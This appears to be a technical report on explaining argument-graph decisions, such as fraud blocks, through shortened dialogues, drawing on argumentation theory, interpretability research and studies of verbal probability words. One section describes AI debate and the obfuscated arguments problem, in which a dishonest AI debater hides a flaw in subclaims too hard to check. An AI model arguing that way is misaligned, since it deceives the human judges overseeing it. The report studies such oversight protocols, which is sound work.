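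The four-layer graph has 80 links. Twenty of them introduce an argument and need a full explanation, while the other 60 need only a reminder. At 25 words per explanation and eight per reminder, the dialogue comes to 980 words, which takes about four minutes to read instead of 80 minutes.

When two claims share an argument, a reminder can replace the reasons behind it the second time, but the explanation must still state how the argument affects the new claim, because the same argument may support one claim and attack another. In an example from Yin and colleagues, a film review supports the claims that the film has a famous actor and an influential director, but attacks a claim about its genre that counts in the film's favour. A user who read only "As I said, the reviewer has a point" could not tell whether the review supports or attacks the new claim.

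The earlier explanation also has to be complete. If the cases for A and B depend on each other, which can happen only in a graph with loops, referring back from B to A is circular. If the user has since successfully disputed an argument and the system has changed the argument's base score, the program needs to recalculate and correct anything it said that depended on the old score.

The user's memory is also a limit. By the fortieth turn, a user may have forgotten what the program concluded on the fifth, so a good reminder briefly restates the conclusion and gives the reasons again if the user asks.

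### What discussion games prove about length

Theorists have proved exact results about dialogue length only for the older kind of graph, which has no weights or supports. These results are about games in which a defender of the topic argument plays against a challenger.

*Two Party Immediate Response Disputes* (Dunne and Bench-Capon, 2001) analyses a game in which each player attacks the other's latest argument. A challenger with no attack left can go back and attack an earlier argument. A defender with no reply left can withdraw everything except the topic argument and start again, but cannot reuse a combination of arguments that has already failed. The defender wins if the topic argument belongs to a set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together answer every attack on the set.

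The number of moves in the shortest successful defence is exactly twice the smallest number of further arguments the defender needs, because each argument answers one challenge. If three are enough, the dispute can end after six moves, but it may take longer. In one of the paper's examples, a defence that could take four moves takes eight because the defender chooses a bad reply and has to start over.

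Showing that an argument has *no* defence can take much longer. Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that in some graphs the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of arguments, however well both sides play. The challenger has to defeat the possible defences one by one, and each defeat may rule out only one combination of arguments. One example with ten arguments takes 15 moves.

The proof uses graphs in which opposite claims attack each other, which creates loops, so this result need not affect a customer who asks why the system rejected their objection. In a loop-free graph of this simple kind, an argument is rejected only if one of its attackers is accepted, so defending that attacker is a sufficient explanation.

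Caminada studied a stricter standard, grounded semantics, which accepts an argument only if it belongs to every reasonable position on the graph. In the standard game for grounded semantics, the defender needs a plan with a reply to every possible attack, so winning one exchange proves little. The plan is a tree that repeats shared arguments as described above. Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* gives a family of graphs in which this tree grows exponentially.

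Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* removes the repetition by letting the challenger concede or withdraw individual arguments. Suppose A attacks B and B attacks C. The defender claims C, the challenger raises B, and the defender answers with A. Nothing attacks A, so the challenger concedes A, withdraws B and concedes C. This takes six moves for three arguments. The total is always twice the number of arguments discussed if the defender chooses, roughly, the replies that rest on the shortest chains of further replies.

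| Arguments in Caminada's example | Standard game: arguments in the full plan | Caminada's game: moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | 16 |
| 12 | 29 | 24 |
| 48 | 16,381 | 96 |

The new game is longer for the smallest graph because the challenger uses extra moves to concede and withdraw. For 48 arguments, the number in the fraud graph, it is about 170 times shorter because the players don't argue again about points they have already settled. In the eight-argument case, for example, the challenger concedes one of the defender's arguments immediately because it has already withdrawn both of that argument's attackers.

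The length of the dialogue depends on how many arguments the defence uses, and there may be several possible defences. Caminada and Harikrishnan (2022), in *Strong Admissibility, a Tractable Algorithmic Approach (proofs)*, note that even guaranteeing a defence within a fixed multiple of the smallest size is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly for every graph. Their own method collects arguments from the bottom of the graph until it reaches the topic, then discards the ones it did not need. It doesn't guarantee a defence close to the smallest size, but on a wide range of test graphs its defences were only marginally bigger than the smallest, and it ran about ten times faster than the existing exact method. The difficulty of finding the shortest defence therefore matters little in practice.

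None of these results covers supports, base scores or degrees of strength. In the games, one good reply is enough to defeat an objection, so the dialogue can skip the others. Under DF-QuAD, as the café thread showed, a reply may barely weaken an objection, and further replies can weaken it more. So a dialogue normally has to mention every argument that leads to the topic argument to account for its exact strength.

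Caminada's bookkeeping does carry over. Yin and colleagues point out that a computer can calculate every strength in a loop-free graph in time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of links. A dialogue that explains each argument once and mentions each link once needs at most one step per argument and one per link. The limit is 95 steps for the fraud graph and 101 for the four-layer graph, which has 21 arguments including the topic. A complete explanation is therefore always possible without the number of steps exploding, but 95 steps is still a lot for someone to follow while their payment is on hold.

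### What length costs the reader

In experiments by Narayanan and colleagues in 2018 and Lage and colleagues in 2019, people checked a system's recommendations against written rules of varying complexity. Longer rules took people longer to use, and new concepts that they had to learn slowed them down more than repeated terms did. If the same holds for dialogues, an intermediate claim such as "the auxiliary facts elements are satisfied" may take the reader longer to understand than a reminder of something familiar.

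Newer trials have mostly compared an explanation with none, or one format with another, and they disagree about how much time an explanation adds. In *Less or More* (2025), people used a very small device to choose among recommendations from a language model. Every kind of explanation slowed them down, but unstructured text added about 2.4 times as much delay as structured text, so layout can evidently matter a good deal when space is limited.

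Explanations cause no clear delay on other tasks. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) asked people to study a video and images of an AI agent's behaviour, assemble an answer from lists and write a short account of how they reached it. They took 3.55 minutes per scenario with explanations and 3.68 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations may have saved as much time on the task as they took to read, or people may have hardly read them.

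*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on any single estimate. Its 128 main participants rated seven charts about AI decisions, with and without written explanations from a language model. With explanations, the median time per page rose only from 21.4 to 22.7 seconds, and it fell for two of the charts. In a second sample of 63 people, explanations made every page take longer, by 80% to 158%. The timer included time spent entering ratings, so neither result measures reading alone. The large difference between the samples still suggests that how carefully people read can affect the time as much as the length of the text does.

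The time a dialogue takes is also different from the effort it requires. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people worked with Bayesian optimisation, a method that suggests which settings to try next in an experiment. They reported less mental demand and effort with explanations than without, and overall workload did not differ significantly between the three explanation formats. The same people worked with and without explanations in two separate phases, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

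*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer assessments on clinicians. The paper attributes the increases it found in their mental load to an unfamiliar kind of information that was harder to interpret and apply, and warns that overly detailed explanations can also add to the load. For a fraud dialogue, this suggests that 12 plain facts about an account could be easier to take in than three statements about the legal elements of fraud.

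*Less or More* also tested an adaptive version that showed the structured explanation only some of the time. People were less satisfied with its recommendations than when the explanation was always shown, and no more satisfied than when there was no explanation at all. Its estimated delay was also somewhat longer than that of the version that always showed the explanation. An explainer who wants to spare the customer effort should therefore be wary of giving only one reason at a time. On the fraud graph, grouping the reasons under each question takes 550 words instead of 1,400 and still mentions every argument.

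## Shortening the dialogue without misleading

Even 550 words is a lot to read about a blocked payment. A program can shorten the dialogue by answering only what the customer asks, treating similar reasons as one, or presenting only the arguments that are enough for the verdict. Each method leaves something out, so the dialogue can mislead even if every statement in it is true.

### Answering only what is asked

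A graph with six arguments is large enough to show the problem. The one used here comes from Čyras, Kampik and Weng's *Dispute Trees as Explanations in Quantitative (Bipolar) Argumentation* (2022), which labels the arguments with letters. The wording below was added for this report to turn the graph into a fraud case.

| Argument | Wording | Link | Base score | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "This payment is fraudulent" | (topic argument) | 0.5 | 0.519 |
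| B | "The order is out of character" | supports A | 0.2 | 0.172 |
| C | "The buyer is a long-standing customer" | attacks A | 0.85 | 0.625 |
| D | "The delivery address is new" | supports A | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| E | "The account placed a similar order last year" | supports C, attacks B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| F | "Someone else changed the account's password today" | attacks C | 1 | 1 |

Under the Quadratic Energy rule, A's supporters outweigh its attacker by 0.172 + 0.65 − 0.625 = 0.197, which raises A from 0.5 to 0.519. If the threshold is 0.5, the system blocks the payment.

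Suppose the customer asks why. The program gives the strongest supporting argument, the new address. The customer then asks for an argument against fraud, and the program gives the long-standing account. When the customer asks what counters that objection, the program gives the password. After each answer, we can recalculate A's strength as if the arguments mentioned so far were the whole graph.

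| Arguments mentioned so far | Strength of A |
|---|---|
| D | 0.649 |
| D, C | 0.481 |
| D, C, F | 0.524 |
| D, C, F, E | 0.5003 |
| D, C, F, E, B | 0.519 |

A customer who stops after one question will think the case is much stronger than it is, while one who stops after two has good reason to think the system made a mistake, because the reasons given so far favour approving the payment. The program can guard against this by doing the same recalculation after every answer. If the arguments mentioned so far would give a different verdict, it should add the missing argument, here a single sentence about the password, without waiting for the customer to ask.

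### Treating similar reasons as one

Grouping can be exact under DF-QuAD, because a single supporter whose strength equals the support total can replace all the supporters without changing any strength further up. In the café thread, the two tweets that support the original report have strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. If we replace them with one argument, "two people agreed", with a strength of 0.625, the report keeps its strength of 0.59375.

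This works only if the grouped arguments all support, or all attack, the same argument and affect no other argument. Grouping a reason for a claim with a reason against it hides both, as in the earlier example of two merged neurons. Grouping also works less well under Quadratic Energy, which adds strengths, because a group's total can exceed 1 and then no single argument can replace the group.

Even an exact grouping can hide a bad argument. A program could truthfully report that two people in the thread rejected "this number is ridiculous", and readers wouldn't know that one of them had only written an insult. Groups are therefore safest when a reader would judge all the arguments in them the same way, and the program should let the reader open each group to see those arguments.

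### Keeping only what suffices

A program can also look for a small set of arguments that is enough for the verdict, instead of grouping arguments. Čyras, Kampik and Weng do this with a quantitative dispute tree, which has the topic argument at the top and some or all of the arguments that lead to it below. The program labels each of these arguments a proponent if it contributes positively to the topic argument's strength and an opponent if it contributes negatively. For example, the password change is a proponent of the fraud argument because it attacks an objection to that argument.

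For weighted graphs, Čyras and colleagues call a tree *sufficient* only if it passes a numerical test, because having the last word on every branch is not enough. If the topic argument's score is above its base score in the full graph, it must stay at or above the base score in the tree and in every larger tree the program could make by adding omitted arguments.

For the fraud case, the smallest sufficient tree keeps A, C, D and F and leaves out B and E. The program can explain that the payment looks fraudulent because the address is new, and that although the buyer is a long-standing customer, someone else changed the password today.

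B and E cannot reverse the direction. In the small tree, F reduces C's strength to 0.425, well below D's 0.65. Adding E raises C to 0.625, which is still below 0.65, and adding B can only help the supporters. A's strength is therefore lowest, at 0.5003, when the program adds E without B.

No smaller tree passes the test. Without F, A's strength is 0.481, and without D it is 0.424. A tree with only A and D gives A a strength of 0.649, but it fails because adding C lowers that strength below 0.5. The test therefore rules out the misleading first answer in the dialogue above.

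The narrow margin of 0.0003 depends on the strength rule. With DF-QuAD, the same four arguments form the smallest sufficient tree, and A's strength never falls below 0.655 whatever the program adds.

Testing every addition could be slow, since there are about a million ways to add some of 20 omitted arguments. But one calculation is enough if the topic argument's strength has risen, the rule is DF-QuAD, and each argument has only one route to the topic, as in the 48-argument fraud graph. In that case, the program can add back all the omitted opponents that can join the tree without bringing an omitted proponent with them, because no other addition can lower the topic argument's strength further.

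A sufficient tree always exists because the full graph counts as one, but there may not be a much smaller one. Passing the test also guarantees only the direction of the change. A customer who hears about C, D and F learns that the case for fraud outweighs the case against it, but not by how much. If the system blocked payments only above 0.51, the four arguments would no longer be enough, because adding E would lower A from 0.524 to 0.5003.

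The guarantee also covers only arguments that are already in the graph, but a customer may raise a new one. In *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues*, Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik (2026) study whether the strength of a topic argument stays above a threshold as a debate grows. They prove that it does in simple cases, such as when new arguments do not point to any old ones. In general, such guarantees are hard to give. In one of their examples, strengthening one argument first raises the topic argument's strength and then lowers it. The program should therefore repeat the test whenever the customer adds an argument.

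### Explaining a change in ranking

A customer may also ask why the system blocked this payment when it approved a similar one last week. The program can compare the old graph with the new one and mention only the changes that mattered. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) defines three ways to identify those changes. The method applies when a set of changes alters which of two topic arguments is stronger.

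In their example, an agent decides whether to buy or sell a commodity. An argument's strength is its base score plus the strengths of its supporters minus those of its attackers, with no limit at 0 or 1. This rule is simpler than the ones above. "Buy" has a base score of 1 and "sell" has 5. A market signal with a base score of 1 supports buying and attacks selling. Buying therefore has a strength of 2 and selling has 4, so the agent sells.

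Then three things change. The signal's base score rises to 2. A new warning, with a base score of 3, attacks selling. A new report, with a base score of 1, attacks the signal and supports the warning. (The paper uses letters for these too.) Buying is now at 2 and selling at 0, so the agent buys. To see which changes explain the switch, we can calculate what the agent would have done under each combination of them.

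| Changes made | Buy | Sell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Signal | 3 | 3 |
| Warning | 2 | 1 |
| Report | 1 | 5 |
| Signal and warning | 3 | 0 |
| Signal and report | 2 | 4 |
| Warning and report | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 2 | 0 |

A *sufficient* explanation is a set of changes that would have altered the ranking even without the other changes. The signal and the warning are each sufficient. By itself, the signal produces a tie, so selling loses its lead.

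A *counterfactual* explanation must be sufficient, and undoing the changes it cites while keeping the others must restore the old ranking. Only the warning meets both conditions. Undoing it leaves the stronger signal and the report, and selling is ahead again by 4 to 2. Undoing the stronger signal instead leaves a tie, which does not restore the old ranking.

A *necessary* explanation is a smallest set of changes, at least one of which had to happen. Here it consists of the signal and the warning, because the report could not have altered the ranking without one of them.

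A program designed to give the shortest answer could choose either sufficient explanation, but the signal would be a bad choice. The new report cancelled the signal's increase, so its strength was 1 both before and after the changes. "The agent now buys because the market signal grew stronger" passes the formal test for a sufficient explanation, even though the increase made no difference. The counterfactual test rules it out. At least one counterfactual explanation exists whenever the ranking changes, although it may have to include every change.

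Finding these explanations takes much longer than calculating strengths. Kampik and colleagues timed their program on random graphs of 5 to 100 arguments, with 50 graphs of each size and changes affecting about a fifth of the arguments. The program was reasonably fast on small graphs. The longest time was around 12.5 seconds, for counterfactual explanations of graphs with about 78 arguments. The program ignores arguments whose base scores and outgoing links stay the same, but 20 changed arguments in a graph of 100 still have about a million possible combinations.

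A 12.5-second wait is tolerable in a chat, but the test graphs were sparse, with about 1.1 outgoing links per argument before the changes. Kampik and colleagues warn that much larger or denser graphs take a lot of computation. They suggest checking only a sample of the combinations, which would make the search faster but could miss the smallest explanation.

### The numbers behind a short dialogue

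In each of these methods, the program has to calculate how much the arguments matter before it can shorten the dialogue faithfully. In the fraud case, it can drop B and E only because it has calculated A's strength with and without them. The customer sees three plain reasons but none of the calculations used to select them.

An obvious way to shorten the dialogue is to give each argument an attribution score and keep the arguments that score highest. For the fraud case, Čyras and colleagues calculate gradient scores, which measure how A responds to a slight change in each base score.

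| Argument | Gradient score | In the smallest sufficient tree? |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.183 | Yes |
| B | 0.158 | No |
| C | −0.134 | Yes |
| E | −0.123 | No |
| F | 0.101 | Yes |

If the program kept the three arguments with the largest scores, ignoring the signs, it would present D, B and C. But in a graph with only those three, A's strength is 0.5, so the rise that the program is supposed to explain disappears. F has the smallest score, yet every sufficient tree includes it. Scores for single arguments do not show which arguments are enough together, so the program also needs to recalculate the verdict using only the arguments it keeps.

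The choice of score also decides which arguments the program labels as proponents and opponents, and Čyras and colleagues point out that people need to agree on a score before they can accept the tree as a justification. By the paper's definition, the labels do not affect whether a set of arguments is sufficient. Someone who sees only the finished dialogue cannot object to the choice of score. The program could at least include the sentence "I have left out two reasons that cannot change the result." This is short, and anyone with access to the graph can check it.

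### Pruning the graph of a language model

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside AI models, make the same kind of cut on a much larger scale. An *attribution graph* maps how the parts of a language model contributed to its next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one by replacing part of the model with an approximation made of "features", many of which match an idea that people can name, such as "Texas". The features active on a prompt become nodes, and each link records how much one node adds to or subtracts from another. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links.

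A pruning program estimates each node's influence on the output along every route, ignoring whether the node raises or lowers it. It keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, then keeps the links that carry about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand to keep important paths while making the graph manageable, and they describe them as arbitrary. Other papers, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), have adopted the same thresholds.

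The length of a dialogue that keeps a fixed share of the influence can still vary. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the 80% threshold for nodes to an image generator. After pruning, the graphs had a median of 310 nodes for features in the image-processing part of the model and 493 for features in the text-processing part, although the text graphs were smaller before pruning. Influence was more evenly spread in the text graphs, so it took more nodes to reach 80%. Similarly, a fraud decision that rested on 40 weak reasons would need a longer dialogue than one that rested on three strong ones.

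*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that a small part of a language model's network can reproduce the model's most likely next words. Like the sufficient tree, this part preserves the main result but not every number.

Pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar ones into "supernodes". The method in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) typically starts with 600 to 5,000 features, keeps 200 to 700 and ends with 30 to 50 named groups. Grouping by hand can take one to two hours per graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model instead, which costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 nodes. In *ADAG* (2026), a language model also writes a summary of each group.

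Patel and colleagues tested their method on 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Even though they pruned much harder than usual, keeping only 40% of the influence, the method found a group of features for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 cases. In two others it missed features that were present, and in one the pruned graph contained none. On arithmetic questions, however, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of the calculation, so a cut that preserves the explanation for one question can distort the explanation for another.

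The last step is to turn the groups into prose. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say roughly that, in the Dallas example, the model identifies the state as Texas and then finds its capital. They tested this explanation by suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real. But the one-sentence explanation leaves out a shortcut that they found the model also uses alongside these two steps.

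Lindsey and colleagues call their simplified accounts "highly distilled and subjectively determined" and estimate that they gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also publish interactive versions of the graphs, so readers can look for what the prose omits. Someone explaining an argument graph should do the same. If the graph really is the decision procedure, they can also calculate exactly what verdict the remaining arguments give.

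### Following one disputed path

AI debate is a way to shorten an argument without first weighing everything in it. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. One breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other challenges one of them, and they repeat this until the disputed point is simple enough for the judge to check.

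*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. A reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes only the step that uses a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that it covers a different version from the one in use. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

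If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and there are six levels of these smaller claims, the full argument has a million claims at the bottom, but the judge follows a single chain of six. The judge does not need to know how much the other claims matter, because an opponent who wants to win has a strong incentive to attack the weakest one.

This works under three conditions. The conclusion must depend on every step, so that it fails if any step is false. The opponent must be able to find the false step, and the judge must be able to check it. A mathematical proof meets the first condition, but a decision that weighs reasons often does not.

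Suppose that a claim with a base score of 0.5 has one attacker of strength 0.6 and five supporters. The system gives each supporter a strength of 0.2 when it should be 0.15. Under DF-QuAD, the claim's strength is 0.536 with the inflated figures and 0.478 with the right ones. An opponent who corrects one supporter lowers the claim's strength only to 0.526, which is still above 0.5. The verdict changes only after the opponent has corrected four of the five. A judge who followed one path would see a small error and reasonably conclude that it made no difference.

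Debate can also fail when an argument has one large flaw that nobody can find. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent cannot tell which one is false, even if both debaters know that one is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it arose without prompting in earlier experiments. A protocol from 2024 avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, but it loses the short path through the argument that made debate attractive.

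In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate an error, the estimator wins. The estimator can therefore respond to a suspected hidden flaw by giving low probabilities to many subclaims, without having to say where the flaw is.

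Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, with a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. (The original version had an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects it by defining stability with each subclaim's overall probability instead of its probability given the others.)

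The case with five supporters is unstable in this sense, since lowering each figure by 0.05 reverses the verdict. The protocol is designed to reject such arguments even when they are correct. This makes sense for training a powerful AI system, where accepting a false argument may be much worse than rejecting a true one. It is less suitable for explaining a decision that a company has already made, because the customer wants to know what the system did, even if a small change in the figures would have reversed the decision.

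Debate is more useful to a customer who wants to contest a particular fact. In the six-argument fraud case, suppose the customer proves that they changed the password themselves. Removing F lowers A's strength from 0.519 to 0.499, and the system releases the payment. A single path, from the verdict to the long-standing account to the password, is enough to settle the dispute. If the customer instead proves that the order was not out of character, removing B leaves A at 0.5003 and the payment stays blocked. The customer cannot tell from the conversation which proof would release the payment, but the program can calculate it.

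## Checking whether the dialogue can rank the reasons

Someone who wants to overturn a decision needs to know which reasons mattered most, because those are the ones worth disputing. The graph of eight tweets about the café siege is a good test of whether a dialogue can show this, since Yin and colleagues wrote a dialogue for it and then criticised the dialogue.

In their dialogue, a user asks why tweet A is not a rumour. The system answers that "replies B and C support A, despite D is against A". When the user asks how A survives D's attack, the system explains that F attacks D and still helps A even though G and H weaken F. These answers are correct, but Yin and colleagues object that "it is unclear how much each argument contributes to the final strength". They add that such explanations stay the same when the base scores change, because the explanations use only the graph's structure.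 We can test this by changing some base scores and rereading the conversation.

### The same conversation for different graphs

C ("yeah terrible") is irrelevant, so it would be reasonable to lower its base score from 0.5 to 0.2. The support total for A is then 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is 0.0375 less than D's attack of 0.4375. A's strength falls from 0.59375 to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.0375 = 0.48125. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so the system now classifies the tweet as false.

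Every attack and support in the dialogue is still there. Given the new verdict, a program could reverse its first answer and say that A fails because D attacks it, despite the support from B and C. The links fit both answers equally well, and only the calculation shows which one is true.

Now suppose E, the tweet "nonsense", also drops from 0.5 to 0.1. E attacks B, so B's strength rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The support total becomes 1 − 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.56, and A's strength becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.56 − 0.4375) = 0.56125. The verdict is "true" again, and the original conversation fits without changing a word.

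To see what each tweet contributed, we can set its base score to zero, leave the others alone and recalculate A.

| Tweet set to zero | Change in A, original graph | Change in A, with C at 0.2 and E at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| B, "pretty sure it was" | −0.0625 | −0.18 |
| C, "yeah terrible" | −0.1875 | −0.055 |
| D, "all reports say 13" | +0.21875 | +0.21875 |
| E, "nonsense" | +0.0625 | +0.02 |
| F, "this number is ridiculous" | −0.03125 | −0.03125 |
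| G or H (each) | +0.03125 | +0.03125 |

Removing C would drop A below the threshold in the original graph, but removing B would not. In the altered graph, the reverse is true. Someone trying to overturn the verdict should therefore dispute C ("yeah terrible") in the original graph and B ("pretty sure it was") in the altered one, but they couldn't tell this from the conversation.

The dialogue never mentions E, but it would not have revealed the change even if the program had mentioned E's attack on B and stated A's exact strength. Suppose B has a base score of 1 and C has 0.25, with everything else as in the original. E then halves B's strength to 0.5, so the two supporters again have strengths of 0.5 and 0.25, and A's strength is again 0.59375. But B now accounts for 0.1875 of A's strength and C for 0.0625.

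### Shortcuts that fail

The links determine whether each reason counts for or against the topic argument, at least when every argument has only one route to it. Yin and colleagues prove that an argument cannot count against the topic if its route contains an even number of attacks, and cannot count in favour if the number is odd. G reaches A through three attacks, so it counts against A. A dialogue can therefore sort reasons into for and against without using any numbers.

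The shortcut of counting the reasons on each side does not always predict the system's decision. In the technical report on their method, Yin and colleagues calculate strengths for the 48-argument fraud graph, with every base score set to 0.5. Although 29 arguments favour opening an investigation and 18 oppose it, the topic argument's final strength is 0.254, so the system does not open one.

The larger branch, with 40 arguments, contains an almost perfect case that the legal elements of fraud are satisfied and an almost perfect case that they are not. These nearly cancel out, which leaves "It is a fraud case" with a strength of 0.501. In the smaller branch, six grounds for denying fraud support "It is not a fraud case". Nothing attacks that claim, and its strength is 0.992. In a complete dialogue, 40 of the 47 reasons would therefore come from the branch that mattered less, and a listener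 who judged importance by the number of reasons would misjudge which branch mattered more to the decision.

Closeness to the topic is another unreliable shortcut for ranking the reasons. Yin and colleagues partly attribute the small influence of G and H to their distance from A. But in their graph for *The Post*, one of the actors affects the film's strength slightly more than the directing does, despite being two links away rather than one. Setting the actor's base score to zero lowers the film's strength by 0.0111, compared with 0.0078 for the directing. In the altered café graph, G and H are three links from A and still count for more than E, which is two links away.

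A program could also list reasons in order of strength. This requires more than the graph's structure, and it partly works under DF-QuAD. If two arguments both support or both attack the same claim, and affect nothing else, deleting the stronger one changes the claim's strength at least as much as deleting the weaker one. Strength is not a reliable guide for comparing a supporter with an attacker. In the original café graph, D is weaker than C (0.4375 against 0.5) but matters more, because D is A's only attacker, whereas B partly makes up for the loss of C.

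### Comparing 47 reasons in words

A dialogue could compare reasons explicitly, with sentences such as "the new address counted for more than the size of the order". The 47 reasons in the fraud graph make 47 × 46 ÷ 2 = 1,081 pairs. At ten words per comparison, reading them all would take about 45 minutes.

This overstates the problem, because once the program has put the reasons in order, 46 comparisons between neighbours are enough to state the whole ranking. They take about two minutes to read. But the program needs scores to find the order, and the comparisons don't show how much more one reason counts than the next. The first reason might count ten times as much as the second or barely more.

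The program could give a shorter answer by grading each reason "very weak", "weak", "moderate", "strong" or "very strong". With 47 reasons and five grades, at least ten reasons must share a grade. Even if the program spreads the reasons as evenly as possible, 198 of the 1,081 pairs are tied.

More grades would help a little. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, official scales of probability words usually have five to nine steps. With nine grades, at least six reasons would share one, and at least 100 pairs would be tied. (Some ties are real. Yin and colleagues note that the six grounds against fraud have exactly the same influence, because they occupy equivalent places in the graph and have the same base score.)

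### How people read "likely" and "strong support"

Grades also work only if the listener understands the words as the program uses them. Researchers have studied this mostly with words for probability, which differ from words for how much a reason counted but raise a similar problem.

US intelligence agencies have an official table that gives each probability word a numerical range. For example, "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people eight sentences from intelligence reports. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the writers meant. The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one. If someone read "very unlikely" as 1–15%, their range would share 10 percentage points with the official range out of a combined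 span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words, with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Words, with the range in a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| Words, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link or the pop-up reported using it or showed signs of using it. A fraud team that puts a key to its grades behind a help button should expect similarly low use.

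Climate reports have a similar problem. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Budescu and colleagues had people interpret sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Their interpretations were consistent with the official meanings 27% of the time when people had a link to the table, and 40% when the numbers were in brackets. The IPCC's overlapping ranges may have made this harder, since "likely" covers everything above 66%, including what the panel calls "very likely".

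Experts disagree about these words too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One thought that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche if triggering an avalanche was "likely". Members of the public took the word to mean anything from below 10% to 100%.

All this makes it hard to convey in words *how much* a reason counted, but ranking the reasons requires less precision. Two customers can attach quite different numbers to "strong" and "moderate" and still get the order right, as long as both take "strong" to mean more. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, according to several reviews, each person uses such words fairly consistently, even though people differ a lot from one another. Other studies dispute that consistency, because the same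 person may read a word differently in another context.

Readers can also get the order wrong. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people's readings of the IPCC's terms overlapped heavily and sometimes reversed the intended order.

Forensic science is a closer parallel to argument graphs, because its experts grade how strongly a piece of evidence supports a conclusion. In *Perceived strength of forensic scientists reporting statements about source conclusions*, Thompson, Grady and colleagues (2018) repeatedly asked lay people which of two statements seemed stronger, then used the answers to rank the statements. People could tell statements meant to be strong from those meant to be weak, so a coarse ranking in words is possible.

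Finer distinctions are less reliable. In *Calibrating the perceived strength of evidence of forensic testimony statements*, Busey and Klutzke (2022) had people place statements about fingerprints on a scale of evidence strength. Fingerprint examiners put "Identification" above "Extremely Strong Support for Common Source", but the public did not distinguish between them.

Of the 143 people whom Busey and Klutzke recruited online, 37 placed the four "support" statements out of order at least once, even though they had just had to sort them correctly to continue. The researchers attributed these errors to carelessness and excluded the 37 people. Carelessness is probably the right explanation, since only 2 of the 45 people they recruited personally made the same mistake. But many customers will also read an explanation carelessly.

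*Perception problems of the verbal scale* (2014), an earlier survey of 400 volunteers, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, finding "serious misunderstandings" of the words forensic experts use in court.

A grade can even make people think a reason supports the opposite side. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, from the National Association of Science Writers, describes experiments by the psychologist Kristy Martire with mock jurors. When an expert said that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution, jurors thought the defendant *less* likely to be guilty. They did not react this way to the equivalent number, 4.5, which means that the evidence is 4.5 times as probable if the prosecution is right as it is if the prosecution is wrong. A customer who hears that a new address is "a weak reason to suspect fraud" may similarly conclude that it counted in their favour,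 although the links alone correctly show that it counted against them.

The meaning of these words varies between fields, so a program has no standard definition to use. *Current state*, a 2026 review of how to assess DNA results, uses a scale on which "very strong support" starts at a ratio of one million. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (2026) cites a scale on which "very strong evidence" means a ratio of 30 to 100. The latter paper concludes that the ratios it measured for facial identification were modest compared with the words on published scales.

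The best-supported remedy is to put numbers next to the words. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* cites an experiment in which 1,202 people read a made-up intelligence assessment. Their interpretations matched the official meanings significantly better when they saw numerical ranges, with or without words, than when they saw only words.

### A conversation with scores in it

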